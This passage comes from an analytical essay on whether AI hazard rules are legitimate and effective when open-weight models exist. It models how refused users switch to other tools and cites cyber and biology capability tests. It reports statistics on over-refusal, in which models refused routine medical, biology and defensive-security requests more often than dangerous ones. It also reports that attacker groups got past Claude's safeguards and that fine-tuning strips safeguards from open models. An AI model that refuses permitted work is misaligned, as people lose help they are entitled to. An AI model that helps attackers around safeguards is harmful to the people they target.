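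Open-weight developers, like closed ones, set a level of risk for others without a mandate. When Zhipu AI published GLM-5.2, it added some risk, however small, for people who had never heard of the company and had no vote on the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

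So the farmer can make much the same complaint against Zhipu as against Anthropic. The blocked virologist has no such complaint against Zhipu, because publishing a model doesn't restrict anyone's research. Anyone who objects to hazard rules only because they restrict users can consistently welcome the release. But someone who says that no company may choose a level of danger for the world has to object to both the rules and the release.

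The two decisions do differ in how easily the company can reverse them. Anthropic can tighten a filter it has loosened, but published weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. This is a good reason to demand more care before a release than before a refusal, but not a conclusive one, since a refusal can also do permanent harm. If a filter delays a vaccine by a year, loosening the filter afterwards won't help the people who died in the meantime.

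Publication has a further problem when many developers can do it, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each agent estimates the step's value to the world and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low. Since one agent is enough, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further above the true value when there are more agents.

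Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that any one developer wrongly thinks it would be beneficial. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one case that Bostrom and colleagues work through, the net harm equals the standard deviation of the developers' errors, which makes *p* about 16%.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
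|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

If the five developers voted and followed the majority, three of them would have to make the same mistake for publication to go ahead, and the chance of that would be about 3%. Developers who can't consult each other could instead require a larger estimated benefit before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, four such agents should act only if they estimate the benefit to be larger than one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.

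Real developers' errors are correlated, because developers read the same safety research and may hire the same testers. If all five made the same judgement, the risk would stay at 16%. On the other hand, real developers also want customers and prestige, while the model's agents care only about the common good. The table is therefore a poor forecast for any actual AI model, but it shows why most developers' caution does little to protect people from the least cautious one.

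The curse can also work in reverse when a project needs everyone's cooperation and one refusal can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A closed developer that wrongly refuses a harmless virology question can't block the work this way if another capable model will answer, so a single company's excessive caution matters less to the virologist than its recklessness would to the farmer.

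Scientists have sometimes decided together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. AI developers would find this harder, since they compete across borders and some doubt the danger is serious. It also isn't obvious that only developers should vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where two of three capable agents favour an action but almost all the millions it would affect oppose it, and they accept that a wider vote might be morally better. A vote among developers alone could also be skewed, because organisations that thought it was a bad idea to build dangerous models may never have built one.

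Some historical cases are awkward for Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, which holds that agents should act alone less often. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its case against them on that concession. Its argument is a fair warning against treating every lone publisher as reckless. But the good record of dissidents and inventors is weak evidence about cases involving a pathogen that could kill millions, where one bad decision might outweigh a great many good ones.

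### Whether restriction needs more justification

A defender of open models might accept all this and still say that the two decisions differ, because people normally have to justify stopping someone but not leaving her alone. A bookshop, for example, needs no mandate to sell a book that a state would have to justify banning. On this view, Anthropic has to justify blocking the virologist, and Zhipu has nothing to justify.

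The presumption is a good one for most software, but it also protects Anthropic's freedom to withhold its own help. It counts much more heavily against a government that bans publication altogether or a company that punishes users for criticising its filter.

The presumption of liberty also weakens when the freedom puts other people in danger. A landowner may plant whatever trees she likes, but she needs permission to build a dam above a village, even if she is confident that it will hold. The villagers don't have to prove that it will burst. Most open-weight models are closer to the trees, and developers shouldn't need everyone's approval to release something like a better spelling checker. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus is closer to the dam. People disagree about where existing models lie between the two, and the presumption of liberty can't settle that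 disagreement.

Another reply is that openness gives power and benefits to people who otherwise have little of either. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that most countries can't train an advanced model themselves. He cites Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips AI models need, and that China and the United States have nearly as many such sites as all other countries combined. An institution elsewhere can download a smaller open-weight model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs without sending its data abroad.

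Gomes also thinks that restrictions without a supervised alternative may push people towards tools that nobody monitors. His evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions, but not how many would-be poisoners do so or whether they succeed. He accepts that the benefits of open weights can't be separated from their risks.

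Any account of what third parties would want should include these benefits. The farmer might gladly accept a slightly higher risk of a pandemic if an open-weight model gave his local clinic better diagnoses. He might also think this a bad trade-off, and the company that published the model didn't ask him. Openness gives the clinic more control over how it uses the model, but the developer still decides whether to publish it. If the next version is much better at virology, the same few people will decide whether to release it.

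## Whether switching defeats the purpose of preventing catastrophe

A farmer who never uses AI gets nothing from a hazard rule except protection. If a poisoner whom Claude refuses can get the same help from an open-weight model, the farmer may not get even that. Stoica raised this doubt about restrictions on American developers. The futility argument turns it into a conclusion:

1. Dangerous users whom a closed model refuses can switch to an open-weight model.
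2. The open-weight model is good enough for what they want to do.
3. They will switch.
4. So the rule prevents nothing.

Switching would make a developer's hazard rule pointless only if nearly all dangerous users switched to open-weight models and lost almost nothing by doing so. People often argue that the rule is pointless by citing a single example, such as a determined attacker who could download a model tonight, but this shows only that some people can get around the rule.

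Even if the argument about switching were sound, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic should help poisoners. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell arsenic to a man who plans to kill his wife just because the shop next door will. But she should refuse because selling it would make her complicit, whereas developers also claim that their rules reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### The lowest dike

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island divided into wedges. Each citizen owns a wedge and builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so one citizen with a low dike can flood everyone, and his neighbours gain nothing by raising theirs. Flood protection on this island is a *weakest-link good*, a public good whose level is set by the smallest contribution.

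Other public goods work differently. If the islanders all carry sandbags to one shared wall, every bag raises it a little, so protection depends on their *total effort*. If several gun crews fire at a single incoming missile, the island is safe as long as one of them hits it, however badly the others aim. This is called a *best-shot good*.

The futility argument holds only if preventing catastrophe is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful developer sets the level of protection for everyone. Anthropic's filter would then make no difference. If prevention depends more on total effort, each refusal stops or slows some people even though others get through. Some security work is a best-shot good. For example, when one company finds a flaw in a widely used program and its maker repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, however careless the other companies are.

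A dike protects only as well as its weakest section because water flows through any gap. But a poisoner must meet the same conditions as a toxicologist to switch to an open-weight model. Preventing catastrophe is therefore a weakest-link good, like the dike, only to the extent that dangerous users can switch easily.

Users can switch between closed models of similar ability with almost no loss. If OpenAI dropped its biology rule tomorrow, someone Claude refused could open ChatGPT and lose about a minute. The effectiveness of Anthropic's rule therefore depends more on what its closest rivals do than on an open-weight model that is half a year behind.

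### Putting numbers on displacement

*Displacement* is the movement of a refused request to another model or source. A simple formula shows how much of a rule's effect survives it:

harm averted = *N* × *b* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

Here *N* is the number of dangerous attempts, *b* is the share that the rule blocks, *s* is the share of blocked people who switch, and *c* is the fraction of the closed model's help that the alternative gives them. The result is in attempt-equivalents, so two people who each lose half the help they wanted count as one attempt averted.

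Suppose there are 100 attempts and the rule blocks 90. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Share who switch (*s*) | Help from the alternative (*c*) | Attempt-equivalents averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 39 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the weakest-link case. The rule still averts a good deal in the second and third rows, where either the alternative is mediocre or many people don't switch. It becomes nearly useless only when *s* and *c* are both high.

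The share blocked, *b*, has to measure what the whole system stops, which could be well below the share of requests the model refuses on a single try. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the tries wouldn't be independent, and the company might close the account first.

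An open-weight model that gives someone half as much help as the model they switched from may pose more or less than half the danger. If a project requires solving ten problems and the open-weight model can solve only five, the project fails unless the person can solve the other five.

Averages can also mislead, because the people who switch most easily may be the most dangerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which publishes such models and so has an interest in making this argument. But the hardware requirement is real. At half a byte per parameter, a model with three trillion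 parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A novice can rent access instead, but the hosting company may then see their requests.

Suppose that 30 of the 90 blocked attempts come from capable groups with *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, and 60 come from novices with *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3. The rule averts about 7 attempt-equivalents among the groups and 53 among the novices, or two thirds of the 90. But if an attempt by a capable group is ten times as dangerous as one by a novice, the rule removes only about a third of the danger. A hazard rule might therefore stop many novices but do little about the capable groups, whom the farmer has most reason to fear.

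### How far behind the open-weight models are

The best public evidence about *c* comes from hacking tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

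GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

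AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek.

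A model's low price can partly make up for its low ability. For the cost of one Opus run, someone could run DeepSeek 71 times. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. But repeated runs don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

These tests have several limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The comparison also stops at closed models from February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and we can't tell from the past lag how soon open-weight models will match them. If closed models improve faster, a five-month lag means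 a bigger difference in ability than it used to.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which agrees with the lower end of AISI's range. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 in July and, according to TechInformed, later published its weights. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models with their outer safeguards switched off. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released closed models. The agencies also tested K3 on 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs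 web pages in Chrome. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 on none.

In these results, the value of *c* for the same model varies widely with the measure used. It is about 0.6 if steps matter (17 ÷ 28.5), about 0.15 if only complete attacks matter, and zero if the attacker needs the most serious kind of break-in. With 90 blocked attempts and 95% of people switching, the rule would avert 39, 77 or all 90 of them, respectively. One success in ten runs is a very rough estimate of how often K3 would succeed.

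Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found mixed results. K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but it had no verified solutions in the hardest set.

### A window that keeps moving

If open-weight models lag closed models by five months, a hazard rule can keep each new ability from most dangerous users for about that long. The delay is temporary, but closed models have usually gained another ability by the time open-weight models catch up.

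Suppose closed models gain a dangerous new ability every three months.

| Ability appears in a closed model | Open-weight models match it after 6 months | Open-weight models match it after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| January | July | May |
| April | October | August |
| July | January | November |

In September, the rule still restricts access to the abilities from April and July if the lag is six months, but only to July's if the lag is four months. The futility argument is right about each ability in the long run, but at any given time the rule may still restrict access to the newest ones.

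Whether this delay prevents harm or only postpones it depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a hospital needs 200 days to protect itself against a new kind of attack. In that time it must get access to a capable closed model and find the weak points in its own systems, software makers must write fixes, and hospital staff must install them. If attackers get the ability on the day the closed model is released, the hospital is exposed for 200 days. If they get it 150 days later from an open-weight model, and the hospital started work at once, it is exposed for only 50. But if the hospital waits until the open-weight model comes out, it is still exposed for 200 days, starting 150 days later.

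AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. That access isn't guaranteed. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face when it was investigating a break-in to its own systems. A developer can give defenders more time by giving them access before the public, as Anthropic did when it provided Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work.

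The developer of an open-weight model can also add some time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August while it strengthened its controls. Two weeks may be enough to repair a few urgent, known flaws, but it is a small part of the 200 days in the hospital example.

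The lag could also grow. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent had reduced its new model's hacking ability before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes a similar cut in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers can keep using K3 and other older downloads, but these changes could slow the rise of *c*. Closed models would then pull further ahead, and each window would last longer.

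### Which models attackers have chosen

The tests show what open-weight models can do for attackers, but *s* depends on what attackers choose. To measure it, a researcher would need to follow dangerous people whom a closed model had refused and see what they did next. There seems to be no public record of that kind, only cases in which investigators found out which models attackers had used.

Several of these attackers used closed models when they could have used open-weight ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. DeepSeek and Qwen were already free to download, and a Chinese state group would have had little trouble finding or running them.

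In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four more hacking groups, one of which worked in Chinese. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says the groups relied largely on versions of Claude and also used DeepSeek. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, mostly with closed models.

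This is awkward for the futility argument, because the groups had little reason to put up with Claude's safeguards if open-weight models were just as useful. But all four of CrowdStrike's groups got past those safeguards, which is awkward for Anthropic. Perhaps Claude was useful enough to justify a lot of effort, or perhaps the safeguards took very little effort to get past. In the formula's terms, the cases suggest that *c* is below 1 and *b* is well below 1.

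Another campaign suggests the opposite. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that attacked several high-value targets using DeepSeek and another commercial model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* adds that the group relied mainly on DeepSeek, targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks and kept a human operator in charge. The group used ARTEX, software that can apparently work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other companies. Changing models is easy for people with tools like that, so *s* could be close to 1.

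The group may have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap, not because other models refused its requests. ARTEX processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input in a single break-in. At the rates AISI measured on its simulated network, that much text would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Opus. The comparison is crude because the group may have used a different version and the mix of text was surely different. An espionage group can afford $1,200, but the difference would add up over 200 targets. The group may also have preferred a Chinese service for reasons of language or secrecy.

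If it did want a model that wouldn't refuse, it could have found one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays TechCrunch's account of tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the testers asked different things.

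The clearest case of almost complete displacement is synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing them. A closed developer that refuses to make such images probably prevents few of them. But image models can run on ordinary computers, and a criminal doesn't need the best one. Breaking into a well-defended network is more demanding, so people who want to do it have more reason to seek a model that is a few months more advanced.

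All this evidence is biased towards cases that somebody could observe. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, but nobody can watch a copy of GLM on a private server, so company reports will overrepresent misuse of closed models. The evidence on CrowdStrike's four groups is less biased, because researchers studied the attackers' own servers and could see every model they used. They had this access only because the groups had left those servers open to the internet, and more careful attackers may well choose different models.

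Refusal can also make attackers harder to detect. When a spy uses Claude, Anthropic has a chance to notice, close the account and warn the victims. It loses that chance if a refusal sends him to a model on his own machine. The formula leaves out this loss, which for some attackers could cancel part of what the refusal achieves. A developer could in principle catch more attackers by quietly monitoring them than by refusing, but it would be helping them until it caught them.

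### Biology

A person who wants to use a pathogen as a weapon has to do laboratory work by hand, with materials that suppliers may refuse to sell him. Even a perfect open-weight substitute for Claude would leave him with most of his difficulties. Such a substitute could help a hacker more, because a hacker's whole project can take place on a computer.

There is good evidence that AI helps novices with the written part. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with advanced models and others with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate in the AI group would be about 34%, not 47%.

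Practical work seems to be different. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks modelled on part of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain this. Only about nine people across both groups finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

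If AI adds little in the laboratory, a biology rule prevents little whether or not people switch models, because the help would be weak from any of them. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), however, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted biological weapons.

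Open-weight models may have caught up sooner in biology than in hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that were already available did about as well. The best scores came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On that test *c* was nearly 1, although answering questions about laboratory work falls far short of guiding a novice through it.

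Developers of open-weight models may have more success in biology by filtering a model's training data. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which this greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous biology. Removing such a model's refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge, although a user could try to teach it some. The method isn't reliable yet, and it failed when OpenAI tried a version on gpt-oss. Hacking is harder to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If more developers filtered successfully, *c* could stay low in biology even if open-weight models caught up in everything else.

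The short window helps defenders less against biological threats than it does in computer security, unless governments have already begun preparing. A software maker can release a fix overnight, but nobody can immunize the world's population that quickly. Developing a vaccine or improving the checks on orders for synthetic DNA can easily take more than six months.

Still, a biology rule can be worth having even if it stops few people, because one successful attack could kill millions. Suppose that over ten years ten people want AI help with an engineered pandemic, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 million people with full AI help and no chance without it. Without the rule, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. With *b*, *s* and *c* all at 0.9, the rule averts 1.7 of the ten attempts, or about 1,400 expected deaths. These numbers are again invented, and they leave out the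 lives that blocked medical research might have saved.

### Small increases in risk

The *marginal risk* of a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Zhang traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Marginal risk is a sensible test because a model that explains a deadly poison no better than a library book adds very little danger.

The futility argument is a claim about marginal risk. If every refused person switches, *s* is 1 and the rule averts *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*), where 1 − *c* is the extra help the closed model could have given beyond the open-weight one. So the rule is pointless only if the closed model would have added no risk. A developer can't consistently advertise its newest model as far ahead of anything people can download and also say that restricting it is futile. The futility argument is much stronger for an ability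 that open-weight models matched two years ago.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that people often find it hard to agree on one. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after 15 releases the chance has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). If every developer compares its model only with the previous one, no developer has to account for the doubling.

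A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021 that OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology, would reveal the combined increase. But it would also make the fifteenth developer look responsible for everything the other fourteen did, when cancelling its release would avoid only the last 5%. The moving baseline is the right one for measuring what a single release changes, but the fixed baseline is more informative for the farmer, who has to live with all fifteen.

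Developers can also use each other as the baseline. Suppose a closed developer drops a toxicology rule because an open-weight model already gives 90% of the same help. Another company then publishes the weights of a stronger model it had been holding back, because the closed model will now answer anyone. Each can truthfully say that it added little or nothing to what was available when it decided. Yet a poisoner who could get 90% of the help before can now get all of it on his own machine, and the closed developer can't reverse that by bringing back its rule.

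## Whether exit can help legitimacy without harming prevention

Since a toxicologist and a poisoner can download the same model, exit seems to make a hazard rule more legitimate only by making it less protective. This dilemma has four steps:

1. The option to leave relieves the mandate problem only so far as refused users can get the same help elsewhere.
2. So far as they can get it, dangerous users can get it too.
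3. A hazard rule prevents harm only so far as dangerous users can't get the help elsewhere.
4. So whatever exit adds to the rule's legitimacy, it takes away from prevention.

The first and third steps seem right, though the first applies only to users the rule restrains, since exit does nothing for the farmer's claim to a say. The second is true in the weak sense that anyone may download a model once it is on the internet, but the conclusion needs the stronger premise that both groups get back the same share of the help they were refused.

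There is no obvious reason to expect that. The two groups differ in money, skill and patience, and they want different things from the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a similar point about a developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights. In Commey's formal model, withholding the weights gives attackers an advantage over defenders only if attackers find substitutes faster.

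### What unequal switching does to a rule

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule blocks 1,000 legitimate requests a year, at a burden of 1 unit each, and 90 dangerous ones, with an expected harm of 50 units each. If nobody can go elsewhere, the rule prevents 4,500 units of expected harm and imposes a burden of 1,000, a ratio of 4.5.

| Help legitimate users regain | Help dangerous users regain | Burden left | Harm still prevented | Ratio | Harm prevented minus burden |
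|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 | 3,500 |
| 80% | 80% | 200 | 900 | 4.5 | 700 |
| 80% | 30% | 200 | 3,150 | 15.75 | 2,950 |
| 30% | 80% | 700 | 900 | 1.3 | 200 |

If open-weight models give both legitimate and dangerous users back 80% of what the rule denies them, the rule matters much less to everyone but is as proportionate as before. The dilemma describes this case well. If legitimate users regain 80% and dangerous users 30%, legitimate users lose much less and most of the protection remains. If legitimate users regain 30% and dangerous users 80%, the rule is barely worth having.

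Even when dangerous users regain only 30%, the open-weight model does more harm than good in this example. It saves legitimate users 800 units but removes 1,350 units of protection. It would break even if dangerous users regained about 18% (800 ÷ 4,500). So exit can make a rule much easier to justify to researchers while leaving the farmer less safe. Anthropic should still keep the rule, which prevents 2,950 units more harm than it causes. A company deciding whether to publish the open-weight model should consider the net loss of 550 units, along with everything else people would do with the model.

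Some burdens remain when people take their blocked questions elsewhere. If the developer scans every user's messages, it still scans the toxicologist's messages about grant applications. If this adds a fixed burden of 300 units, the ratio starts at about 3.5 (4,500 ÷ 1,300), and equal switching lowers it to 1.8 (900 ÷ 500). A rule that relies heavily on monitoring therefore gets harder to justify as alternatives improve, even if both groups switch equally.

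Small differences in speed also have larger effects over time. In Commey's model, the share of a group that has found an adequate substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the group's rate of finding one. Nobody has measured the real rates, but for illustration Commey uses 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which means average waits of about 17 and 13 months. If the two groups in the example found substitutes at these rates, 50% of the legitimate users and 61% of the dangerous ones would have one after a year. The ratio would fall from 4.5 to 3.5 after one year and to about 2.1 after three. Commey also considers rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, at which the ratio would instead rise to about 16.5 after one year.

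### When an older model is enough

A legitimate user loses little by switching if a less advanced model can already do her task. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5 with three older models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. On 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused about 17%. The older models refused fewer than 1% and got about 95% right. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and all three older models answered 215 of those correctly.

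The older models were weaker substitutes on harder material. On questions for medical specialists, Opus 4.8 got 53% right, while Fable got 66% of those it answered. Fable refused 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Opus 4.8 refused none of them, but its first suggestion was correct only 27% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases Fable had refused, it answered 104 and put the right disease first in 39% of those, though the cases it answered may have been easier than the rest.

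All three older models are closed, so the results show that a less advanced model can be enough, but not that GLM or DeepSeek would do as well. Help with exam questions is also easier to replace than help with new research. The tests came before Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August.

Whether an older model is enough for a dangerous user depends on what he wants to do. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in through Chrome, so an attacker who needed that would have gained nothing by switching to it. Someone who wants to make a well-known poison probably doesn't need this year's best model. So the inequality is likely to favour legitimate users when a rule covers only the newest abilities, and to shrink when the rule also covers things models could do two years ago.

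### Hardware, skill and money

Running the largest open-weight models privately is too expensive for most people in either group. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Zhang puts the price of one widely used Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000, so 64 would cost about $2.6 million. Zhang also cites a study by Oftedal of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A small clinic couldn't afford the chips either. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its sarin programme, so cost wouldn't stop every group that might want to kill large numbers of people.

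Smaller models and hosted services cost everyone much less, so skill matters more. An open-weight model may refuse the toxicologist too, and she may not know how to change it. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can undo a model's safeguards in minutes. A skilled attacker could do this easily, but most nurses wouldn't know how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

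The safeguards in a downloaded model may therefore stop a nurse and a careless criminal but not a competent hacking group. If the nurse's question is harmless, the safeguards should not stop her. An open-weight model that answers ordinary medical questions without modification would help her more than one she has to retrain.

### Patience and the fear of being caught

A poisoner has more to fear from monitoring than a toxicologist does. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could discover misuse that might support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A dangerous user might therefore prefer to run an open-weight model on his own machine, even if Claude never refused him.

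Some people with strong reasons to avoid monitoring have used Claude anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a suspected Russian hacking group that attacked Ukrainian government and military targets and used AI at nearly every stage. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that two Chinese military projects used Claude despite having domestic alternatives. The article suggests that Claude may have been better or more convenient for the work. These users may have thought the risk worth taking, or they may not have expected Anthropic to notice. But these cases come from Anthropic, which can't observe the people who went elsewhere because of its monitoring.

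Legitimate users can dislike monitoring too, especially if they handle patients' records or trade secrets. There seems to be no study of whether it drives away more legitimate users or malicious ones.

How long plotters would wait matters because open-weight models eventually catch up. Zhang estimates how long plotters prepare from 272 terrorism cases in the United States. About one in five took ten days or less, half took no more than about 95 days, and a quarter took more than 285. AISI put open-weight models' lag in hacking at four to seven months. If plotters were willing to wait as long as those in Zhang's data planned, the slowest quarter could wait out the lag, but the fastest half could not. The comparison is loose because Zhang treats the planning times as a proxy, and a plotter who can't get help from AI may carry on without it.

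Legitimate users vary just as much in how long they can wait. A biologist with a three-year grant can put a question aside until next spring, but a doctor treating a poisoned child can't. Hugging Face couldn't wait for a better open-weight model while it was investigating a break-in. In an emergency, the attacker has usually chosen the moment, so delay tends to hurt the defender more. Nobody seems to have measured how long blocked users wait, either.

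### Biology and hacking

A virologist whose question is blocked may regain everything she lost if an open-weight model answers it, because she already has a laboratory and years of practice. A novice who gets the same answer still has to do the laboratory work. In biology, displacement to open-weight models therefore probably helps legitimate users more than untrained dangerous ones. This difference gives no protection against a state programme with its own virologists.

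Hacking requires nothing comparable to a laboratory, and attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Commey adds that generating possible attacks is often easier than checking every repair, and that repairs only protect people once they are installed. So even if attackers and defenders regain equal help from an open-weight model, attackers may be able to use it sooner.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models can give defenders much of the help that closed models refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from students who were defending live computer systems in an American competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Campbell and colleagues also write that attackers with unrestricted tools avoid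 such refusals, but their data covers only defenders, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders gained more from open-weight models.

How much prevention exit can undo also depends on whom the rule stops. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task resembled work on antivenom and mentioned a toxin, while one dangerous task asked for help producing a protein that only the attached file identified as a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents or their providers' filters refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. In nearly every combination, the refusal rate was higher for the routine tasks.

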